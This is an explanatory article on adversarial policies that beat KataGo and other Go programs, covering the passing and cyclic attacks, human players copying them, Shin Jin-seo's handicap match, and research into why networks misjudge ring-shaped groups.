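The strongest passing adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 KataGo network playing without search. Even without search, the network is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

When KataGo uses 8 visits, the adversary wins only 15% of games with its ordinary search. Predicting KataGo's replies more accurately helps at 8 visits, but the attack fails at 32 or more. In the games the adversary loses, KataGo plays on until the board is very full.

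Search helps so quickly because two consecutive passes end the game. When a simulation includes a pass by KataGo followed by a pass by the adversary, the search uses the exact result under the rules instead of the value head's mistaken estimate. With only a few visits, the search may never reach the second pass.

The abstract of the research's first version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with nearly superhuman search. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the same title said that KataGo's creator, David Wu, had tried to reproduce this and found that the network passed wrongly without search, but that a tiny amount of search stopped the error completely. Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to ordinary matches, which produced the much lower figures above.

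### The dispute over scoring

Many Go players did not accept that KataGo had lost, because it would have won easily under human scoring. In the LessWrong discussion, one frequent player argued that KataGo passed because it correctly recognised a won position in which no further move could gain anything. On this view, the researchers scored the game under different rules from the ones KataGo was playing by.

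Tony Wang, the paper's lead author, replied that the adversary did win on a technicality, but said KataGo's training had covered it. He said KataGo would not have won the published example games under any area-scoring rules it has ever supported. The researchers had also turned off the optional features that make KataGo pass sooner for the convenience of human opponents.

The effect of search supports this reply. With a few more visits, the same network under the same rules stops passing, which would make no sense if it had been playing correctly by human rules. After another commenter pointed this out, the player withdrew the objection and agreed that KataGo was playing badly in unfamiliar positions.

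Another commenter made a narrower objection that held up. They argued that the network is meant to suggest moves for the search, so an error that the search corrects is hardly a fault in the program. People rarely run KataGo with so few visits. Training the network to recognise these positions without search could weaken it elsewhere, or make it drag out games its human opponents consider finished. The commenter also doubted that KataGo had been "trained to be aware" of the technicality. Its programmers had given it the rule, but its training games may rarely have contained a position where the rule changed the winner.

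Gleave and colleagues reply that, from a machine learning standpoint, it is largely a lucky coincidence that the attack fails under human rules, because KataGo has no built-in notion of how people play Go. They suggest that the weakness lasted for years partly because nobody could use it to beat KataGo in an ordinary game.

The passing attack therefore exposes a real error under the rules KataGo was using, but the error has little practical importance. Neither objection applies to the cyclic attack, because it wins by capturing stones and works against deep search.

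### A rule against early passing

Wang and colleagues stopped the passing attack with a change to KataGo's code. The patched program may pass only if it has no legal moves left, or if all its legal moves lie inside its own pass-alive territory. After each search, the code sets the probability of any other pass to zero.

The patch also forbids moves inside KataGo's own pass-alive territory. Without this restriction, a program prevented from passing might fill in its own eyes and lose a safe group.

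The passing adversary lost all 1,600 evaluation games against patched KataGo, which confirms that it had been winning only because KataGo passed. The patch weakens KataGo only slightly in ordinary play. Against the unpatched program, patched KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits.

The patch introduces the weakness in seki that another adversary learned to exploit. In one example game, Black leads and the only unsettled area is a seki. Unpatched KataGo, playing Black with 128 visits, passes and wins by 8.5 points. Patched KataGo has to move, plays into the seki, and loses by 25.5 points. The patch also makes KataGo keep playing long after a game is decided, which is tedious for human opponents. Because it relies on a hand-written algorithm for this one mistake, it cannot help with mistakes nobody has noticed.

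### How the cyclic strategy emerged

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary from scratch against patched KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied sample games from throughout the training. In every win he examined, the adversary made a decisive capture that its opponent had misjudged, but the way it set up the capture changed several times.

The early play that beat only the weakest network in the curriculum followed no plan that Pelrine could identify. It exploited how often KataGo's early networks miscounted liberties.

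After about 220 million training steps, the adversary had a recognisable strategy. It gave up most of the board and let KataGo build one very large group with few liberties. It set up many ko fights and single stones in atari around that group. KataGo would often fill one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, and the adversary then captured everything. The strategy worked consistently against the 2022 network without search, but almost never against the same network with 4,096 visits.

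The weakest network began to do better at this point, though Pelrine's analysis suggests that it did not recognize the trap. When far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, much as human beginners do, and some of them happened to capture a stone in atari and save the large group. The 2022 network played more efficiently and did not capture such stones.

From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly captured cyclic groups, which loop back on themselves and enclose other stones. It still struggled against opponents that used search until nearly 500 million steps, because KataGo's last chance to escape often came only a move or two before the capture, where a search could find it. Towards the end of training, the adversary learned to set traps that became inescapable earlier.

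### A cyclic game from bait to capture

*Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, covers a game between a late version of the adversary and patched KataGo, which plays Black with 1,600 visits.

1. **The opening.** The adversary plays poor moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human player in its place would also have a large advantage.
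2. **The bait.** At move 20, the adversary starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board. The group has a shape called a square four, which normally cannot make two eyes, so it looks dead. Elsewhere the adversary stays close to the edges and lets KataGo dominate the centre.
3. **The loop.** KataGo's stones surround the bait and join up into a ring. At move 74, the adversary begins using the bait to help surround the ring. It needs more than 100 further moves to finish, and KataGo leaves many of them unanswered, perhaps because it is already so strong in that area.
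4. **The last chance.** Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. Even someone who had played Go for only a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the adversary's move 189 makes escape impossible.
5. **The capture.** KataGo loses the ring. The game lasts 298 moves, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

Even after enclosing the bait, the ring still needs two eyes, a connection to a safe group, or a way to capture some of the stones around it to be safe. The adversary removes these options one at a time, while KataGo's network continues to rate the ring as safe.

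In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Sometimes it swings wildly first. In another game on the same page, KataGo plays White with 4,096 visits, and the two sides fight a ko near the end:

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
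| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The adversary captures the group at move 273 and wins by 140.5 points. The adversary's own estimates change much more slowly over the same stretch and are less confident. KataGo's estimate can reflect the danger at one turn but no longer reflect it two turns later, so it is a poor warning even late in the game.

### Win rates and training cost

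The strongest cyclic adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's visits | Pass rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | Off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

The matches without the pass rule show that the adversary does not depend on any odd behaviour caused by the patch. The last two rows are less precise because they represent only 50 games each, with 41 and 36 wins. The difference between them could easily be chance, but the fall from 97.3% could not. To finish the longer searches in reasonable time, the researchers ran 10 parallel threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million. Splitting the same search over more threads tends to weaken it, so the last row may slightly understate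 the strength of a ten-million-visit search.

Most games end with large margins, because the adversary either captures a huge group or gives away most of the board without capturing one. Among the sample games on the website's page *Cyclic attack* that were played with ten million visits, the adversary's wins range from 89.5 to 167.5 points, and its two losses are by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also looked at ten of the adversary's losses. In all ten, it had formed a ring or come within one stone of forming one. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo save it. Some of these blunders came from the adversary's search, which predicted that KataGo would not defend, so the adversary delayed the capture. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting to another group. KataGo may have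 detected the danger, but the moves were also typical of a player tidying up a won game.

Against KataGo with 8,192 visits, the cyclic adversary won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the same sizes on which it built rings. The passing adversary won games on every size from 7 by 7 up, but it faced KataGo without search.

The cyclic adversary's training took 2,223 GPU-days, over a hundred times as much as the passing adversary's. Earlier versions already did well against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits:

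| Training, in GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

These shares depend on an estimate of KataGo's own training, because volunteers contributed part of the computation. The earlier, documented part took 6,730 GPU-days and produced 1.23 billion training positions. The 2022 network had trained on 2.90 billion. If the later positions cost at least as much each as the earlier ones, the total is at least

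6,730 × 2.90 / 1.23 ≈ 15,900 GPU-days

The researchers think the later positions probably took more compute, since they came from larger networks and deeper searches. In that case, the adversary's true share of compute is below 14%.

### Why more search helps KataGo but does not save it

An unlimited search would never make a mistake, so KataGo must become safe at some number of visits. The adversary's falling win rates suggest progress toward that point, but they could fall even if KataGo evaluates rings no better than before. Deeper search also makes KataGo harder for the adversary to predict, and it might lead KataGo to build fewer rings. Wang and colleagues compare this last possibility to a person who is unlikely to eat a poisonous mushroom because they hate all mushrooms.

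More search improved KataGo's judgement when the researchers tested it directly. They took ten games that KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each game, Pelrine found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and the researchers let KataGo search that position again with more visits. It ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000.

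The adversary can compensate by making the capture unavoidable further in advance. The researchers compared 25 of the earlier version's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 of the final version's wins at ten million. They counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the ring until its capture, assuming the fastest capture but including any delaying moves KataGo played. The average rose from 6.4 to 8.4, and chance would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time.

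Two extra moves can make a trap much harder to find. If three moves are worth considering at each turn, the two extra moves multiply the number of sequences to check by 3 × 3 = 9. The search formula adds to the difficulty when the value head rates every continuation as a near-certain win, because the move that saves the ring then looks no better than the others. The search gives it little preference until some of the lines it explores come close to the capture.

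In the hardest test, the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits and let it search each one with a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. The researchers say a billion visits is about a hundred times more than programs typically use in tournaments against each other. Even ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so searching more is not a practical defence.

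### Why more search does not help the adversary

Against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best when its own search used between 128 and 600 visits. Larger searches brought no improvement and may have made it slightly worse.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the strategy does not benefit from looking further ahead. It works because KataGo misjudges the ring, and the adversary's network has already learned to exploit that mistake. A longer search also relies more on predictions that ignore KataGo's search, so small errors can add up over many moves. This could explain why extra visits might even hurt the adversary, though the researchers did not test it.

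### Amateurs beat the adversary

Strong KataGo versions beat professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary.

The evidence that KataGo beats professionals is indirect. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins against leading professionals and calculated KataGo's rating from games between programs. They estimate that the 2022 network is stronger than the best human players from about 128 visits. At 512 visits, they rate it at about 4,500 Elo, compared with 3,845 for the top-rated person at the time. This calculation assumes that a program that beats strong programs also beats the people those programs beat, and that kind of reasoning fails for the adversary. But the estimated gap at 512 visits is very large, and the adversary's main matches gave KataGo at least eight times that many visits.

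*Human games* reports that Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat both adversaries. He beat the passing adversary by 253.5 points as Black and 314.5 as White, and the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The cyclic adversary used the same network and the same 600 visits per move as it had when it beat KataGo, which was using ten million.

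## What superhuman means when people can copy the attack

Kellin Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. Other people have since beaten other programs the same way. If an amateur can reliably beat the strongest Go programs, it is fair to ask in what sense they are superhuman.

### Programs the adversary had never faced

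The cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without any retraining, and its search still predicted their moves as if KataGo were playing.

Tony Wang explained why such low rates matter in the discussion of a 2023 LessWrong post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should win a share of games equal to

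1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

The adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo. That win rate corresponds to a rating about 580 points below the opponent's. The top-ranked person at the time was rated 3,828, so anyone who won 3.5% of games against that player would be rated about 3,245, among the best 250 players in the world. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any person, so winning 3.5% of games against it should take even more skill. Yet the adversary lost to Tony Wang, who describes himself as a weak amateur.

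The adversary's rating depends heavily on its opponents. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo, but its results against people on a public server put it at about 17 kyu. An Elo rating predicts results only if a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones.

One commenter took the low win rates as evidence that only KataGo had the flaw. Tony Wang replied that the adversary also beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo by capturing rings, and the commenter withdrew the objection. David Wu, KataGo's creator, had tested both programs by hand, along with MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero. All three badly misjudged positions with rings. Wu thinks the adversary did worse against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo mainly because it had not trained against them, though their styles of play may also make rings harder to set up.

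### People learn the attack

Pelrine played a top-ranked KataGo bot, unconnected to the research team, on the online Go server KGS under normal conditions for human players. Wang and colleagues report that he won more than 90% of the games. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically any opponent, human or computer. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

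The LessWrong post ranks Pelrine at about sixth dan amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. It also explains how human players can follow the adversary's strategy, and recommends starting the capturing race even if it looks lost, because the program will often play elsewhere. The attack still requires ordinary Go skills, since the attacker has to keep the group inside the ring alive and stop the ring from breaking out.

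Pelrine's wins also show that the attack does not require an exact sequence of moves, access to the victim network's outputs during the game, or many practice games against each program. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore study an open program and use what they learn against a closed one.

People had found weaknesses in Go programs before the cyclic attack. Some programs misread ladders or went wrong in a complicated opening, Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. A player could also sometimes beat a program by replaying the key moves of a game it had lost. Developers have added countermeasures for ladders and the Flying Dagger. Tony Wang said that, as far as the team knew, the cyclic attack was the first to consistently beat top programs using substantial search without repeating specific sequences of moves.

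According to Wang and colleagues, other people have used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. The evidence on Golaxy, another Chinese program, is weaker. A video on Bilibili showed Golaxy and FineArt misjudging prepared positions with cyclic groups, but Tony Wang cautioned that this did not prove anyone could create such a position in a real game. The person who posted the video also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving them a nine-stone handicap.

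### Ke Jie's account

Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, described a similar method on a livestream in August 2026. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 三言财经, Ke said that people can now more or less beat the best programs by pretending to be stupid. The person plays chaotic moves, and the program follows along and is gradually worn down. Ke said that researchers first used a very weak program to beat strong ones, and people then found they could do it too, even after giving the program nine stones.

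This is Ke's own account, and the report doesn't identify the game, program version or search setting. The details closely match the published research and Pelrine's results, so Ke may have been describing those rather than new wins of his own. "Chaotic" also makes the method sound easier than it is. Simple scripts that played odd moves did poorly against KataGo once it used even a little search.

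Ke added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the weakness in 2017, though nobody outside DeepMind can check whether AlphaGo had it. He had previously said he would not feel confident against AlphaGo even with a three-stone handicap in his favour.

### Estimating KataGo's strength in ordinary play

Wang and colleagues estimated the 2022 network's rating through a chain of other programs:

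1. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits per move in its 20 straight wins against professionals. The researchers assumed that it would beat the world's best player at least 90% of the time, a lead of about 400 points. Since that player was rated 3,845, ELF OpenGo's rating would be at least 4,245.
2. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, for a rating of 4,395. The best network from KataGo's original paper was slightly stronger than this version when both used 1,600 visits, so the researchers gave it the same rating at 80,000 visits.
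3. Cutting that KataGo network's search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points, which leaves 3,561.
4. The 2022 network, playing without search, won only 27 of 3,200 games against the original network with 1,600 visits. That puts it about 823 points lower, at 2,738.

The researchers then measured how much the 2022 network gains from searching:

| Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Comparison with people |
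|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2,738 | A weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | Among the top 500 |
| 512 | 4,500 | About 650 points above the top-rated player |

Each doubling of the search adds a roughly constant number of points. The original network gained 834 points from a fiftyfold increase, or about 150 points per doubling.

The assumption in step 1 is somewhat generous, because a 20–0 record is also consistent with a true win rate as low as 83%, which would mean a lead of about 280 points instead of 400. Every rating in the table would then fall by about 120 points, but KataGo at 512 visits would still be more than 500 points ahead of the best person. The larger caveat is still that ratings may not carry over from one opponent to the next.

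The researchers checked the estimate for play without search against rankings on the KGS server. Three bots using a slightly weaker KataGo network, without search, ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th, near players who were in Europe's top 100. The comparison is imperfect because people may play less seriously online, and some may inflate their rankings by secretly using a program. People can also play the same bot repeatedly and adapt to it while the bot stays the same, so its ranking already reflects some attempts to exploit it.

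### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. He took Black and received two handicap stones in every game. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30-second overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

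| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to 이 (2026) in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. An unexpected early move by KataGo had led to a rout, 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

Shin played more cautiously in the second game. He chose the Flying Dagger opening, which had once given Go programs trouble, but he aimed to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo recovered ground in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was going to lose. He regained control and protected his lead through the endgame. The game lasted 4 hours and 50 minutes.

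In the third game, Shin followed his plan to avoid major fights and concentrate on secure territory. At move 80 he began an attack that gave him a large area of influence from the top of the board to the centre, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He turned this into territory and counted the score repeatedly as he closed out the 221-move game.

These wins look like strong ordinary play. Shin started each game ahead, avoided complicated fights that his opponent could read better, and kept enough of his lead to win. The same plan would make sense against any stronger player. The third game also shows no sign of the misjudgement that the cyclic attack depends on. Shin's estimated chance of winning reached 99% in the opening, and he won, whereas in a typical cyclic game KataGo estimates that it is very likely to win and then loses.

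Shin's results also don't form a cycle like the one involving KataGo, its adversary and amateurs. Shin, the world's best player, beat KataGo when given a head start, and nothing suggests that players weaker than KataGo would beat him.

KataGo narrowed the gap in both games it lost. In the second game, Shin started about 17 points ahead and won by 4.5. In the third, he started 18.5 points ahead, according to 观察者网, and won by 11.5. These results fit the view that KataGo is the stronger player, especially as Shin also had far more time to think. They cannot show how games without a handicap would have ended, since both sides would have played differently.

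The match was still a considerable achievement for Shin. KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals, according to the South Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, and people in the Go world would have considered a single win a success, according to the news agency Yonhap (both cited by 观察者网).

Some coverage made the result sound like a victory on equal terms. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves out the handicap, and the article opens by saying that Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo on 21 July. Shin had already beaten it two days earlier, and Pelrine had done so by 2023 while giving it nine stones. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, claims more narrowly that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and notes the two-stone handicap.

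### Three meanings of "superhuman"

People use "superhuman" for at least three different properties of a Go program:

- It beats the best people on average when they play normally.
- It beats every person, including those who have prepared specifically for it.
- It doesn't make game-losing mistakes that people would avoid.

KataGo easily meets the standard for normal play. Rating estimates put it well above the best human player at modest levels of search, and Shin's match supports this. Some of this evidence is indirect, but no plausible correction to the estimates would put an ordinary professional ahead of KataGo at thousands of visits.

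The 2022 network was not superhuman against prepared opponents. Pelrine had prepared well enough to beat KataGo even after giving it a handicap that should have made the game hopeless for him. KataGo's developers have since trained it on cyclic positions, so those wins do not show how well a person would do against its latest networks.

KataGo also made mistakes that people avoid, such as leaving a ring of stones undefended when a simple move would have saved it. Avoiding such mistakes is a different standard from beating prepared opponents, because a program could misjudge positions that no opponent knows how to reach.

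*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that Go programs are probably not superhuman because prepared players can beat them. Its author compares the attack to preparing for a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Someone who beat Carlsen with a winning line from a computer, a friend or a book would still get credit for the win. In the author's view, players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and the win counts wherever that knowledge came from.

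One commenter objected that the strategy came from an expensive training run against KataGo. They doubted that someone who found a winning strategy by querying a perfect simulator of Carlsen millions of times could take full credit for the win. As far as Wang and colleagues know, people had used KataGo for years without discovering the cyclic weakness, which supports the commenter's point that human players did not find it themselves. But Pelrine played his games unaided. He also beat Leela Zero, which the adversary had never trained against, so he did not need a simulator of every opponent.

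The Carlsen comparison is also weak because Carlsen would study a surprising loss and avoid repeating it, whereas a frozen program can keep losing the same way indefinitely. A prepared opponent who beats Carlsen once therefore does much less damage than Pelrine did to KataGo.

A better reply to the post is that "superhuman" ordinarily refers to normal play. By the post's own account, AlphaGo lost one of its five games to Lee Sedol in 2016, yet everyone agreed that the era of human dominance in Go was over. So people did not expect a superhuman program to win every game, let alone withstand anything an opponent might prepare. Wang and colleagues use the word the same way when they call KataGo superhuman in the title of a paper about beating it. By that standard, the post is wrong to say that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, though it is right that strong amateurs could beat them.

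The post's original claim that Go had been "unsolved" caused a separate argument. Some people in AI call a game solved once a program plays it better than people. In game theory, a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, and nobody has done that for Go on a full-sized board. After several commenters objected, the author agreed to change the title, but still thought people should stop calling Go a finished problem for AI and treat it more like StarCraft.

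## Why the networks misjudge cyclic groups

Go programs built by separate teams all misjudge large rings of stones, so the cause is probably something the programs share. The open programs share three obvious features: convolutional networks, self-play, and training games in which large rings rarely appear. Nobody has read the faulty rule directly out of a network, so the evidence comes from editing positions, comparing activity inside networks, and training programs that lack one of the shared features.

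### Shortcuts that fail on a loop

David Wu, KataGo's author, thinks the networks learned shortcuts that work for ordinary groups and fail when a group loops back on itself. He illustrates this with false eyes in his interview with Go Magic. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false, because the stones around it then form separate chains that connect only through the eye.

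This rule of thumb fails for a shape called the two-headed dragon, in which two chains form a loop and meet at one eye on the left and another on the right. Both eyes are false under the diagonal rule. But a stone played in the left eye captures nothing, because both chains still have a liberty in the right one, and the same holds in reverse, so the group is alive. The diagonal rule uses only the points next to an eye, while the correct answer depends on whether the chains meet again on the far side of the loop. Wu says that people also misjudge the shape at first, but usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

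False eyes show how a local rule can fail on a loop, but they don't explain the attack by themselves. The diagonal rule would make a network treat a living ring as dead, while in the attack KataGo makes the opposite error and treats a doomed ring as safe.

Wu's other proposal correctly predicts the direction of the networks' error. Posting on a Go forum as lightvector (*Ars Technica article about go*), he suggested that a network judges a group by something like walking along it in every direction, counting liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A large loop has no ends, so the network keeps going and counts the same liberties repeatedly.

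In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he described how a network could carry out such a count. Each convolutional layer can move information only to neighbouring points, so the count has to pass from stone to stone over many layers. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own, to the north, and counts of 3 and 1 arrive from the east and west. The count that continues west is then 4, and the one that continues east is 2. Each stone's total is the sum of the counts arriving from both sides and its own liberties, which here is 5.

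In an invented example, a row of 20 stones has 4 liberties, each touching a single stone. The counts stop at the ends of the row, and every stone gets the correct total of 4. If the ends are joined to make a ring that still has 4 liberties, the count travelling in each direction goes all the way round in 20 layers and includes every liberty. The two counts then add up to 8, and after 40 layers they add up to 16, so a group that is four moves from capture appears to have plenty of liberties. A real network need not count this literally, but any method that adds up contributions along a group without tracking where they came from has the same problem.

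The networks have no difficulty with small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye. A few layers are enough to cover these loops, and they appear often in training.

Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this is roughly what happens, or at least that convolution and scarce data together are the main reason. In the later interview he was more cautious, saying that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

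### What happens when the loop is broken

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* questioned whether counting fully explains the errors, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large loop and fails when there is one, so the loop must be responsible.

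Wu had also edited positions to check this. In one example, a group completely surrounds an enemy group and connects back to itself, and KataGo misjudges it. In two others, the inner group is still surrounded, but the surrounding stones do not form a closed loop, and KataGo judges the position correctly. A crosscut can break the loop without letting the inner group escape. It is a square of four stones in which each colour occupies one diagonal and neither is connected. Wu found the same pattern whether most of the loop's liberties were outside it or shared with the group inside.

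This test is the most direct evidence of what triggers the mistake, because it separates the loop from other features of the attack that might have confused KataGo, such as a surrounded group or a long capturing race. On the forum, Wu also ruled out ko fights, which are hard for programs, as the source of the error. His test is informal, however, and he reports that the pattern is consistent across many positions without giving a count. One also cannot tell from the edits which wrong rule the network uses.

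Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the same effect in the outputs of the network's layers. Each layer outputs many channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. They gave the 2022 KataGo network pairs of positions, one with a cyclic group and one changed just enough to break the loop. In the pair they illustrate, the positions differ by one stone. The outputs are fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 they differ strongly in a few channels. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern.

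The researchers then gave the cyclic position to a later KataGo network that had trained on such positions. Its activations differed from the 2022 network's in the same few channels that removing the loop had changed, and in a similar way.

These channels are therefore probably involved in the weakness. But the researchers only compared activations. A stronger test would alter those channels while the network evaluates a ring and check whether its judgement changes. A difference that emerges deep in the network would be consistent with a count that needs many layers to travel around the ring, but also with many other calculations.

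### Too few rings to learn from

If loops were common, training could correct a network that first learned a rule that fails on them. Wu estimates that large cyclic groups whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and is often news among Go commentators. A rule that handles loops correctly would rarely help, and it would be harder to learn and take up more of the network's capacity.

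The wrong rule also gives the right answer for some rings. Wu, writing as lightvector, pointed out that a ring often survives, either because it has enough liberties or because eyes that would normally be false keep it alive. Training on those games reinforces the network's judgment that rings are safe. When a ring is in danger, self-play often fails to reveal the error because both sides misjudge the ring.

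KataGo's later training supports this explanation. From December 2022, its developers started a small share of self-play games from positions that already contained cyclic groups. After two months, with the share at a few tenths of a percent, Wu reported that KataGo's moves and evaluations had changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving. He concluded that cyclic groups must have appeared in a much smaller share of games before, too few for the network to learn a general rule.

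Rare examples can still be numerous, however. The 2022 network had learned from more than 50 million games. If only one in 10,000 contained a useful example, that would still be over 5,000, far more than a person needs. The explanation therefore also has to include how inefficiently networks learn from rare cases.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that networks extrapolate from ordinary groups, and that what they learn there does not carry over to loops. Adding examples by hand has corrected most of the positions that KataGo used to misjudge, but there are too many ways to combine a loop with the other features that can decide a capturing race. These include how many liberties each group has, which liberties the groups share, how large their eyes are, whether there is a ko, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Wu expects that the network will still misjudge some combinations.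 A person who understands why the loop matters can apply the idea to all of them.

### Testing a network without convolutions

Convolution was an obvious possible cause because it is local and every program known to have the weakness appeared to use it. KataGo's network was never entirely local, since its global pooling layers share averages and maxima across the whole board. But these values don't record which stones connect to which, so pooling alone would not reveal a loop.

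A transformer is a better test because it can pass information between any two points in a single layer. When Wu proposed his explanation, he said a transformer might or might not have the same trouble, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go. Tseng and colleagues then replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design originally developed for images, and trained it from scratch on its own self-play games. The strongest version had 16 layers and took 563 GPU-days to train, about 3.5% of the GPU-days estimated for the 2022 KataGo network.

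The transformer trained more slowly than a convolutional network and played worse with the same computation during play, so it needed a lot of search to reach a high level. *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, estimates its rating at 3,877 Elo with 32,768 visits, which is comparable to the best professionals and just short of superhuman. With 65,536 visits, it beat the seventh-dan professional Yilun Yang by 12 points and won one of two games against Ryan Li, a fourth-dan professional.

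It was still vulnerable to cyclic attacks:

| Opponent | Transformer's visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic adversary, no further training | 512 | 2.5% |
| Cyclic adversary retrained against the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 2.5% win rate is close to the adversary's rate against ELF OpenGo and likewise suggests a shared weakness. The retrained adversary made that weakness clear, tending to build small groups inside the ring and fill the board with stones until little open space remained.

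In one of its games, the transformer completed the ring at move 248 and captured the bait inside it at move 255. The capture should have helped, but the adversary built a new group in the same space. By move 283 nothing could save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with his own cyclic attack.

The transformer misjudged cyclic positions on boards as small as 11 by 11. Distance is unlikely to be the main problem, because information travels a shorter distance on a small board and can cross any board in one step in a transformer. A network with access to every point still needs a method for tracing a loop. A transformer can also learn to add up liberties without checking whether it has already counted them.

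Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, but their experiment shows only that removing convolutions is not enough to fix it. Convolutions could still make the mistake easier to learn, and the researchers say a much deeper transformer or another design might avoid it.

### A mixed network that loses less often

Ju, Wu and colleagues at Academia Sinica in Taiwan got a more encouraging result by combining the two designs. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) introduced ResTNet, which places transformer blocks between groups of convolutional ones. The version for full-sized Go has seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. The team trained it and a network of ten convolutional blocks on a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server, then compared the two.

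For the main test, they took positions from 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had played KataGo. Each position already contained a ring. Both networks played every position 30 times against the adversary, for 720 games each. The researchers report a "being attacked rate", the percentage of games in which the adversary's attack succeeded:

| Measure | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
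| Attack succeeded, average | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Lowest and highest rate for any position | 20% to 96.67% | 0% to 50% |
| Average squared error on who ends up owning the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |

ResTNet had the lower attack rate from all 24 positions, so the improvement does not come from a few easy cases.

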